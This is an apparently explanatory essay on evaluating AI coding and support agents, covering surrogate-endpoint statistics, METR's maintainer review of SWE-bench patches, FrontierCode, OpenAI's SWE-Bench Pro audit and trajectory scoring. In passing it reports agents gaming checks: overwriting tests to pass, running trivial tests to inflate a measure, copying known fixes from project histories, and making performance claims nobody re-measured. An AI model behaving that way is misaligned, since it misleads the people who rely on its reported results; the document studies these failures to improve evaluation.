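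Schultzberg uses two constructed cases to prove that user-level and trial-level validity are independent. In one, half of the changes raise the score by 1 and half by 2. Within each experiment, the change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's criterion holds exactly. But the link between score and outcome differs from one change to the next. Each point moves the outcome by +1 or −1 if the change raises the score by 1, and by +½ or −½ if it raises the score by 2. Every change therefore moves the outcome by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the size of the score increase doesn't help predict which.

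In the other case, each change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, but the two have separate random noise. A change's effect on the score therefore predicts its effect on the outcome perfectly. But in every experiment, two users with the same score have different expected outcomes if they were given different versions, so Prentice's criterion fails.

### A rule for releasing, testing or dropping a change

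Next, the team turns past experiments into a decision rule. It chooses an acceptable risk, say 10%. It releases a change if the probability that the true online effect is zero or negative is at most 10%, drops the change if the probability of a positive effect is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

Schultzberg calculates these probabilities by assuming that the effects follow a normal distribution. If a new change improves the evaluation score by x points, then:

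expected online effect = mean online effect + b × (x − mean evaluation effect)

b = C ÷ (V + e²)

Here C is the covariance between the true evaluation effects and the true online effects of past changes, V is the variance of the evaluation effects, and e is the standard error of the new evaluation result. A noisy evaluation has a large e, which makes b smaller and moves the prediction towards the average.

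In the support-agent example, past changes raised the evaluation score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points on average. With V = 4, e = 1 and a true R² of 0.6, b is 0.093, and the online effect has a standard deviation of 0.216 around its expected value. If a change gains 2.94 points on the evaluation, its expected online gain is 0.05 + 0.093 × (2.94 − 0.5), or about 0.28 points. That is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so there is a 10% chance that the online effect is zero or negative. The surrogate threshold effect is therefore 2.94 points, and the team can release any change that gains more than that.

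The rule would release 14% of changes and drop 6%, but the other 80% would still need an A/B test. It could settle 43% of changes without one if R² were 0.9, but only 3% if R² were 0.3.

### Errors in the record of past changes

A team never sees true effects, only estimates from a limited number of tasks and users. This makes a surrogate look worse than it is. In the example, true differences between changes account for 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, of the variance in measured evaluation effects. For online effects the share is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. A team that simply squared the correlation in its records would get:

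0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

It might then give up on an evaluation whose true R² is 0.6. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement variances before calculating R².

Other errors make the surrogate look better than it is. If a team scores the same user sessions it uses to measure the outcome, errors in the scores and in the outcome measurements can be correlated. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.5, the estimated R² rose from 0.6 to 0.98, and 11.6% of released changes had no benefit or did harm, above the 10% limit.

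Mixing different kinds of change can also make an evaluation look predictive when it isn't. Suppose the score doesn't predict the outcome among prompt edits or among model swaps, but model swaps have larger average effects on both the score and the outcome. The combined record will still show a correlation. Schultzberg constructs a case in which two groups each have an R² of 0 but a combined R² of 0.81.

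Schultzberg considers comparing benchmarks across models the extreme form of this mistake. A much stronger model usually scores higher on a benchmark and is more useful, so the benchmark looks well validated. But that pattern is weak evidence that a two-point gain from a new scaffold will help anyone.

The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations with a 5% limit, 20% of records with 100 past changes were misleading enough to break the limit, compared with 6% of records with 400.

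### Losing the outcome data once the rule is in use

After a team adopts the rule, it A/B tests only the changes in the middle. It releases the changes with the largest gains untested, so it no longer learns how they affect users. Schultzberg proves that the remaining tests are compatible with any failure rate among the untested releases, from 0% to 100%.

A simulation shows how this could go wrong. From the seventh round of development, changes that raise the evaluation score by more than two points benefit users less and less, as might happen if developers were exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation. The team still releases about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, but 31% of those released bring no benefit or do harm, against a promised maximum of 10%. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

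The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the rule would release anyway. When the simulated team tested 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds.

### A trial run on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. The sample had 183 headline changes, each from a separate randomised experiment. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked.

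Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise could not explain a weak result. Even after the correction, R² was only 0.023. Under the rule, releasing a headline untested would have required a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 headlines went to an A/B test.

This is a poor guide to how well AI evaluations work in general, because a headline that withholds the point may well attract more clicks than a clear one. Schultzberg chose this mismatch between clarity and clicks partly to show that an evaluation can be precise and still fail to predict the outcome. The example also shows that the rule can block every release when the evidence is weak. The analysis leaves open whether the surrogate works better for particular kinds of headline change, since each kind had only 9 to 27 examples.

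### Pass marks and process measures as surrogates

In agent evaluations, a change to the model, scaffold or instructions corresponds to the drug, and value in use corresponds to survival. Examples of value in use are a repair that keeps working or a customer who doesn't need to call again. A pass mark is fairly close to value in use, as recovery from shock was to survival in the trial of 546C88, but it can still mislead.

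Medical chatbots can perform far better in tests than when people use them for help. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a trial in which language models identified the right condition in 95% of cases when given a complete description from a doctor. Members of the public who used the models identified it in 34% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them.

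Raman and colleagues broke down this drop. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the descriptions, and to 64% when the patient and the model exchanged several messages. They attribute the last 30 points to what happens after the model replies, such as whether the user accepts the answer. A better benchmark could include patients' own descriptions and longer conversations, but a benchmark alone can't show what users will do with the advice. These figures compare levels of performance, so they don't show whether improving on the benchmark would have helped patients.

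A process measure is further removed from the final outcome than passing is, and it plays the role that suppressing irregular heartbeats played in CAST. An agent that tests its own edits may be more likely to pass, and a repair that passes may be more likely to hold up in use, but either link may not hold. An evaluator who shows that careful attempts pass more often has shown only that two surrogates are correlated.

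Suppose a coding agent passes 70% of tasks when it tests its edits and 50% when it doesn't. Its developer adds an instruction to test every edit, and the agent complies. If the agent had mostly skipped testing in projects that were difficult anyway, the pass rate might not change. To validate the process measure, the developer would need to make a series of such changes and measure how each one affects both testing and the quality of the repairs in use.

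Some process measures are part of the target outcome rather than surrogates for it. An airline that requires an agent to get a customer's consent before charging a card may care about consent for its own sake. If so, an agent that charges the card without asking has failed at part of the target outcome, and no trial is needed to show that.

### How agents differ from patients

A doctor can't give a patient a drug, then return the same patient to the start and withhold it. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic limit on what medical trials can reveal about surrogates. But an agent's developer can restore the same files and run the old and new versions on the same task, many times if the results vary. This shows which tasks the new version gains or loses, whereas a medical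 trial can estimate only averages. The developer can also change the process directly, for example by preventing an agent from running tests and seeing whether its repairs get worse.

Developers can rerun an agent, but they can't rerun the experience of the people who depend on it. The same customer can't encounter both versions for the first time, and a repair may take months to cause trouble. To measure value in use, developers often have to rely on randomised comparisons, as doctors do, though a large product lets them run many more. Lassere and colleagues had 18 trials, while Schultzberg's example assumes 200.

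Agents also leave nearly complete logs of their actions, whereas much of the causal path in CAST was inside the heart and could not be observed. If an agent passes by overwriting the tests, the commands are in its log, and a reader can find the bypass before it does any harm. The log does not include the computation inside the model or what happens to the work after the agent finishes.

A more awkward difference is that developers can train an agent on the measure they use to judge it. In CAST, counting patients' extra heartbeats did not affect how often they occurred. But an agent rewarded for running tests may learn to run trivial ones, which raises the measure without improving its work.

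Schultzberg's rule assumes that the next change will come from the same population as the past ones. Training on the measure breaks that assumption, much as a new class of drug can break the link between a surrogate and survival. If a process measure predicted good work when developers only observed it, they would therefore need to run new A/B tests once they began to train on it. Even without training, repeatedly adjusting a change can weaken the rule, because a team that stops as soon as the change clears the threshold will release mostly changes that barely clear it.

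## Coding agents whose patches pass the tests but would not be merged

Before a change goes into an open-source program, one of the project's maintainers usually reads it and decides whether to merge it into the official code. A maintainer can notice problems that tests miss, such as a fix that works today but will confuse the next person who edits the file. The decision to merge is still a proxy for how useful a patch is in practice, but it is a closer one than passing the tests. Researchers can compare maintainers' decisions with test results without waiting months to see which fixes hold up.

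### How SWE-bench turns an old bug into a task

The SWE-bench benchmark draws on the history of open-source projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Each task begins with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that a developer has since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the developer's changes. The agent's edits make up a patch, or proposed change.

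The grader then runs two groups of tests, and a patch must pass every test in both. Tests in the first group failed before the developer's repair and passed afterwards, so they check whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair, so they check whether the agent has broken something that used to work. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) notes that the grader also resets the test files, so any tests the agent wrote do not affect its mark.

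Suppose a program crashes when a user leaves the date blank. One patch handles blank dates, while another hides every error the date function can produce, including ones users need to see. If the tests try only blank and valid dates, both patches pass, but a maintainer would probably merge only the first.

AI companies have routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench with 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers vetted the tasks. Three developers checked that each task had a clear issue and appropriate tests. Epoch AI still estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors.

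### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a direct comparison of test results and maintainers' judgements. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

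The main analysis used patches that had passed the tests, and METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected the rest. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that valid work had failed the tests on only one issue.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. The agents had not been told to write proper tests, so METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the agents. The maintainers could not run their usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader.

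METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged in real life. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. METR uses the 68% as a baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

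A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted figure of 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores stay the same. METR reports an average gap between tests and maintainers of 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
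| Unadjusted | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted for the human baseline | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing AI patches, even after the adjustment.

The adjustment divides by 68%, which assumes that the rejections of human patches were noise and that the same noise would affect equally good AI patches. The 68% comes from 47 patches, so its standard error is about seven points. METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. If the true baseline were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The gap remains in both cases, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 24.2 points.

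The distortion looks larger in METR's estimates of the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if it means that maintainers would merge the patch. These estimates are rougher because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate.

### Why the maintainers said no

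The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main kinds. Some patches did not fix the problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The share of each kind differed between models in ways the test scores do not show.

Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though more of its patches also passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of passing patches in the sample rose from 51 to 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more. Attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only slightly more passing patches (63), but its code was better written and maintainers accepted more of it. A developer who followed only the test score would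 therefore have overrated the upgrade to Opus 4 and underrated the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 passed about as often as the newer Claude models (61 patches), but its code quality was substantially weaker.

METR also found evidence that the gap is growing but calls it weak, which seems right. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if only the leading model at each date is counted.

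The study does not show that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and conventions. The reviewers might also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already in their projects. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

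### Newer models and stricter requirements

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points such as readability. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the requirements it meets.

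Some of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. Other checks limit which files an agent may change and how much it may change them. A judge model reviews the patch's design and whether it follows conventions.

One task asks the agent to replace scattered warning messages with calls to a new function. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text as with a correct patch, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The fault is small, but it is an ordinary reason for a reviewer to send a patch back. It breaks one of the task's blockers, so the patch scores zero.

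In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has tasks that need larger changes and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness. If an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, for example, the agent should fix both. Scores fell by very different amounts:

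| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and SWE-2 is less than five points on the older version and more than 21 on the newer one. Cognition made the tasks bigger and the standards stricter at the same time, so the scores don't show which change widened the gap.

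These scores show that the best models of October 2026 still often missed requirements that a project's own developers considered essential. But 45.5% is not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share that clears them is at least as high as the score. The scores also are not adjusted, as METR's are, for how often maintainers reject human work, so they cannot extend METR's series to newer models.

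Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. Elsewhere in the announcement, the 81% covers only false positives, meaning bad patches that pass, and compares FrontierCode with SWE-Bench Pro alone. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, which also makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

### Tests that fail good patches and pass bad ones

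Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient, and SWE-Bench Pro has both problems. It is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with tasks collected automatically from public and private projects. As in SWE-bench, a patch has to pass new tests for the requested change without breaking what already worked. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but by July it had audited the benchmark and withdrawn the recommendation.

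OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code for each of these, ran the tests and studied how models had failed. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

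Some tests required details of the code that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed patches that worked. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests checked, and others pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the 4.1% that the agent review found. Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither would have caught faults in tasks it had not flagged.

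Errors in both directions do not fully cancel out. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least ten points come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete patches that got through weak tests. Others may be correct patches from a model that guessed an unstated requirement or had seen the answer.

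SWE-bench Verified also has tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of its tasks that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. METR found a lower rate, one wrongly rejected issue in 27, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI chose the tasks most likely to be faulty and counted tests that could reject a correct patch. METR counted actual patches that failed the tests but that a maintainer would have merged, in a small, non-random sample. If METR's figure is too low, its estimate of how many patches maintainers would accept is also somewhat low.

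A third problem is that an agent can pass by finding the existing fix. The bugs are old, so the developer's fix may be online, in the project's later history or in the model's training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the later history before it runs SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that Cognition allows legitimate use of the internet but scores a run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. These measures can't remove solutions that a model memorized in training.

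Asking maintainers would not expose copied repairs either. A copied repair is the same patch that the project merged, so a reviewer who saw only the code would have no reason to reject it.

### What else is in a passing patch

Goel and colleagues at Microsoft examined what agents add to a patch beyond what the tests need. They took 7,660 passing attempts by 18 models, most of them on SWE-bench Verified and the rest on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they classed the block as unneeded.

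necessary share = code blocks whose removal makes a test fail ÷ all code blocks

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which many maintainers would welcome. In the code itself, the share of changes that were necessary was slightly higher for agents, averaging 88.7% compared with 86.4% for developers.

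The remaining 11% or so of an agent's code blocks are not needed to pass the tests. Goel and colleagues ran small programs to compare behaviour with and without these blocks, and 89% of the blocks they checked changed what the software did. For example, a block might raise or hide an error on an unusual input. Such a change could be a sensible precaution or a new bug, but the patch passes the tests either way. Very little of this code was left over from debugging. Agents wrote 83% of it while making the repair itself, so deleting scratch work at the end would not remove it.

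A block counted as unneeded may still be useful, because the benchmark's tests miss things. Goel and colleagues therefore tried a second standard, which also counts a block as needed if it has the same effect as something in the developer's patch. By that standard, agents came out 4.5 points worse than developers instead of 2.3 points better. However, the second standard favours developers because it uses their own work as the reference. The safest conclusion is that agents and developers differ little on average.

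Models differ in how much unneeded code they leave, and on SWE-bench Verified their success rates did not predict this. Across the 18 models, the correlation between success rate and necessary share was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved similar shares of tasks, 80.6% and 81.4%. Sonnet 5 had a necessary share of 92.2%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was one of three models that left significantly more unneeded code than developers did. On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

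Agents also write tests that are useful to maintainers, but SWE-bench discards them before grading. When the researchers planted small bugs in the repaired programs, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 77% for the benchmark's tests. About 5% of all the planted bugs were caught only by the agents' tests.

### Is merging a sound endpoint?

The comparisons with maintainers treat their decisions as a better measure than the tests, but there are reasons to doubt that they are. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. The adjusted gap between test pass rates and maintainer approval rates also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could come from the project's standards or from that reviewer's.

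Merged code can also be flawed. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding overlooked cases. One of their automated audits found a security vulnerability in a merged change.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, tested merging as a measure of success most directly, by checking whether merged patches made the improvements the agents had promised. They collected 1,262 patches that agents wrote to make software in 582 projects faster or less wasteful. Of the patches that maintainers had either merged or rejected, 57% were merged.

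Ordinary tests can't detect whether a patch makes a program faster, because a slow program that gives the right answer passes them too. Only 11% of the patches came with a performance test or benchmark, and patches with tests of any kind were no more likely to be merged than those without. In one example, Devin reported cutting a calculation in a scheduling program from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Its new test allowed 2 seconds, and a maintainer suggested tightening that to 1. The project merged the patch about an hour after Devin submitted it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

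Qi and colleagues timed the code before and after 30 merged patches, using workloads of three sizes. Eighteen patches delivered the promised improvement, 3 delivered less than promised, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover. All 30 came from the patches that changed a test, so the proportions may not hold for patches that did not.

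Rejection was not a reliable sign of a bad patch. Of 23 rejected patches with a claimed improvement, 6 achieved it in a quicker check. Qi and colleagues warn against comparing 6 of 23 with 18 of 30 to conclude that maintainers choose fairly well, because the two groups were selected differently and judged by different rules.

Whether a project merged a patch depended largely on its history with agents. Acceptance rose from 33% in projects that had merged few earlier agent patches to 84% in those that had merged most of them. Neither the kind of inefficiency nor the presence of a measurement made a detectable difference. Relying on that history may be partly justified, since a project that has had good patches from an agent has reason to expect more. But an agent could raise its merge rate by working for projects that accept agent patches more readily. With some products, including Codex and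 Claude Code, the person running the agent usually merges the patch, so there may be no independent decision to merge.

METR's study avoids much of this. Its reviewers did not know who had written a patch, had no stake in the result and were paid to look carefully. Their verdicts are therefore a better check on the tests than GitHub merge rates, though they still depend on reading the code rather than watching it in use. An evaluator can check a claim about speed directly by timing the program, as Qi and colleagues did. The quality of an ordinary bug fix is harder to measure because it depends partly on what later developers have to do to the same code.

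## Coding agents with equal solve rates and different ways of working

A maintainer who reviews a patch sees the finished change, but only the trajectory shows whether the agent found the cause of the bug or tried edits until one worked. Researchers have compared large numbers of trajectories and found it much easier to show that agents work differently than to show that one way of working is better.

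### Sixty pairs of agents with matching solve rates

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyses 143,209 trajectories from SWE-rebench, a benchmark like SWE-bench but with more recent issues. The trajectories came from 125 configurations, each a specific combination of model, scaffold and settings.

Agents in different scaffolds issue commands in different formats, so the researchers wrote a parser, a program that uses fixed rules to sort each command into a category such as searching, reading, editing or testing. They then calculated six measures for each attempt:

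- the number of actions
- the share of actions spent searching and reading
- the number of edits to files other than tests
- the number of times the agent ran the project's tests
- the number of times the agent repeated a command that had just failed
- the number of actions after the last edit or passing test

Next they looked for pairs of configurations that had the same scaffold, different models and solve rates (success rates) within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. They found 60 such pairs. Two agents counted as different on a measure if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

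Agents vary from run to run, so some differences would appear by chance. To find out how many, Badertdinov and Golubev compared each configuration with itself. They randomly split four of its five runs on each task into two pairs and treated the pairs as if they came from different agents.

| Measures that differed | Same agent, two halves | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
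| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.78% | 96.7% |

The 30.5% is about the chance of at least one false alarm in six independent tests, each with a 6% false alarm rate (1 − 0.94⁶ ≈ 31%). A difference on one measure therefore means little, but chance is a poor explanation for differences on three.

The control rules out chance but doesn't measure the size of the differences, and with enough runs even a gap of one or two actions can be statistically clear. Some of the gaps were large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same scaffold, both resolved an issue in the PyPSA project in all five runs. Opus 5 averaged 62 actions and ran the tests 12 times, while Sol averaged 15 and ran them 3 times. On another task that both always solved, after its last edit, Opus 5 ran the relevant tests, then the full test suite, and then checked which files had changed, while Sol ran one relevant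 test and stopped.

Counting actions can exaggerate such differences. On a third task, Opus 5 took 67 actions and Sol took 12, but Sol may have looked at just as much code. Opus 5 made many narrow searches, while Sol read 800 lines of a file with one command.

The parser is another source of error. Six language models labelled a sample of 500 actions, and the parser agreed with their consensus on the main category 82.4% of the time. No human checked the labels. Agents favour different commands, so the parser may misclassify some agents' actions more often than others', which could distort comparisons between them. The total number of actions is a more reliable measure because it doesn't depend on the categories.

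The two agents in a pair may also have solved different tasks. If each solved half of them with little overlap, some of the differences in behaviour would come from getting stuck on different tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because both agents solved the tasks in the three examples above every time.

Nobody checked whether the differences matter in use, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Sol made all its PyPSA edits through short Python scripts, while Opus 5 made about half of its edits by redirecting text into files. Users would probably not care about that difference, but running the full test suite might matter a great deal. Badertdinov and Golubev leave for future work the question of which workflows are preferable.

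### How AgentLens scores a trajectory

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to grade agents' ways of working as well as describe them. They collected 2,614 trajectories from eight models, all using the OpenHands scaffold, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The program, AgentLens, first labels each action with a stage: exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what the agent has already done, so reading a file is normally exploration, but reading it again after editing it is verification. As a check, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions, and where they reached a consensus, the program matched it 93.8% of the time.

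AgentLens then merges five passing trajectories for the same task into a reference graph. Trajectories that begin with equivalent actions share a path, and the path splits where they diverge, so the graph contains several routes to a pass. Actions can be equivalent without being identical, such as searches for the same thing with different tools. AgentLens never scores a trajectory against a graph that contains it. Only 47 tasks had enough passes to build a graph, which left 1,815 trajectories, 1,136 of them passing.

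AgentLens compares each trajectory with the graph for its task and calculates four signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Whether the agent took the reference steps in roughly the same order | 0.20 |
| Set coverage | The share of reference steps the agent took, in any order | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Whether the agent moved forward through the stages without backtracking or blind retries | 0.30 |
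| Temporal profile | Whether the mix of stages early, midway and late resembles the reference | 0.35 |

The combined score is the weighted sum, from 0 to 100. Coherence, for example, works out roughly as:

coherence = forward moves ÷ (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries ÷ all moves)

Suppose an agent makes 12 moves, of which six go forward to a new stage, two go back and four stay within a stage. If four of the 12 are blind retries of the same edit, the agent's coherence is 6/8 × (1 − 4/12), or 0.5. An agent that explores, edits and tests without going back scores 1.

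AgentLens uses a different score to sort trajectories into tiers. Half of it comes from coherence and from coverage of the closest route through the graph. Another 40% comes from how many of the reference's stages the agent completed, how similar their order was to the reference's, and structural alignment. The last 10% depends on whether the attempt passed. A pass that scores 70 or more is Ideal, one that scores at least 47 but below 70 is Solid, and one below 47 is Lucky.

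### Lucky passes

Of the 1,136 passes, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Every model's rank changed when Sahoo and colleagues ordered the models by pass quality instead of solve rate.

| Model | Lucky share of passes | Quality of passes (rank) | Solve rate (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 67.4 (1) | 86.8% (2) |
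| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 66.2 (2) | 87.9% (1) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 63.4 (3) | 34.9% (8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 59.2 (4) | 42.9% (7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 58.3 (5) | 45.9% (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 56.7 (6) | 77.3% (3) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 56.1 (7) | 64.6% (4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 54.7 (8) | 59.9% (5) |

GPT-4o moved the most, from last place to third. The quality column covers only successful runs, which can inflate the score of an agent that solves only the easy tasks, but the order was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once. When Sahoo and colleagues averaged the scores of all attempts, including failures, GPT-4o came fourth.

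AgentLens also sorts lucky passes into five kinds. In 42 of them, the agent used brute force, trying one thing after another until something worked. Another 41 were incomplete repairs, 19 were very short runs with no verification, 5 involved excessive exploration, and 15 took a different but valid approach. Those 15 are not lucky in the ordinary sense, and excluding them lowers the overall lucky-pass rate to 9.4%.

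The label therefore covers very different behaviour. The short unverified runs averaged about 34,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), compared with 857,000 for the brute-force runs. GPT-4.1 used 2.6 million tokens on a one-line fix in Django, a web framework, and kept exploring for 57 steps after the tests passed. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the opposite fault, producing 17 of the 19 short unverified runs.

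Passes labelled "Ideal" aren't necessarily efficient. Multiplying how often each of the five kinds of waste tracked by AgentLens occurred by the number of steps it wasted gives an average of about 13 wasted steps per Ideal pass and 7 per Lucky pass. Regression loops, in which an agent repeatedly returns to earlier work, occurred in 48% of Ideal passes and 18% of Lucky ones. Blind retries, when they occurred, wasted more steps in Lucky passes (11.4, compared with 2.7 in Ideal ones). Ideal runs also tend to be long and thorough, so the waste may be a smaller share of their work.

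The category of incomplete repairs is also questionable. AgentLens infers that a repair is incomplete from its low overlap with the reference, without testing the patch any further. One issue in the Requests project accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. Sahoo and colleagues describe a GPT-5.3-Codex run on this issue that wrote a script to reproduce the bug but didn't edit the source code, and a GPT-4.1 run that made no edits. SWE-bench's tests are supposed to fail on unrepaired code, so either AgentLens missed the edits or the grader passed runs that had fixed nothing. In either case, the runs aren't good evidence of a correct patch reached by a bad process.

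### A score tuned on the pass mark

Sahoo and colleagues chose the four weights by trying many combinations on 278 separate trajectories and keeping the one that best distinguished passes from failures. The cut-off for a lucky pass comes from the same trajectories, where a combined score of 46.4 was the best dividing line between passes and failures. They rounded this up to 47 and applied it to the tier score, which uses a different formula with weights they do not explain.

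A lucky pass is therefore roughly a pass that resembles a failure, which is an awkward basis for a measure meant to show what the pass mark misses.

Sahoo and colleagues treat the link between quality score and passing as a sanity check, since a score unrelated to success would be hard to interpret. On the 1,815 new trajectories, a randomly chosen pass had a higher combined score than a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time. They argue that AgentLens is useful because of the cases where score and outcome disagree, such as passes with low scores.

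Any imperfect predictor of passing will give some passes low scores, so a low score doesn't show that a pass was lucky. It might be poor work that happened to pass or good work that the program scored too low. Telling these apart takes a third measurement besides the score and the pass result, such as a maintainer's verdict on the patches or the agent's results on later tasks.

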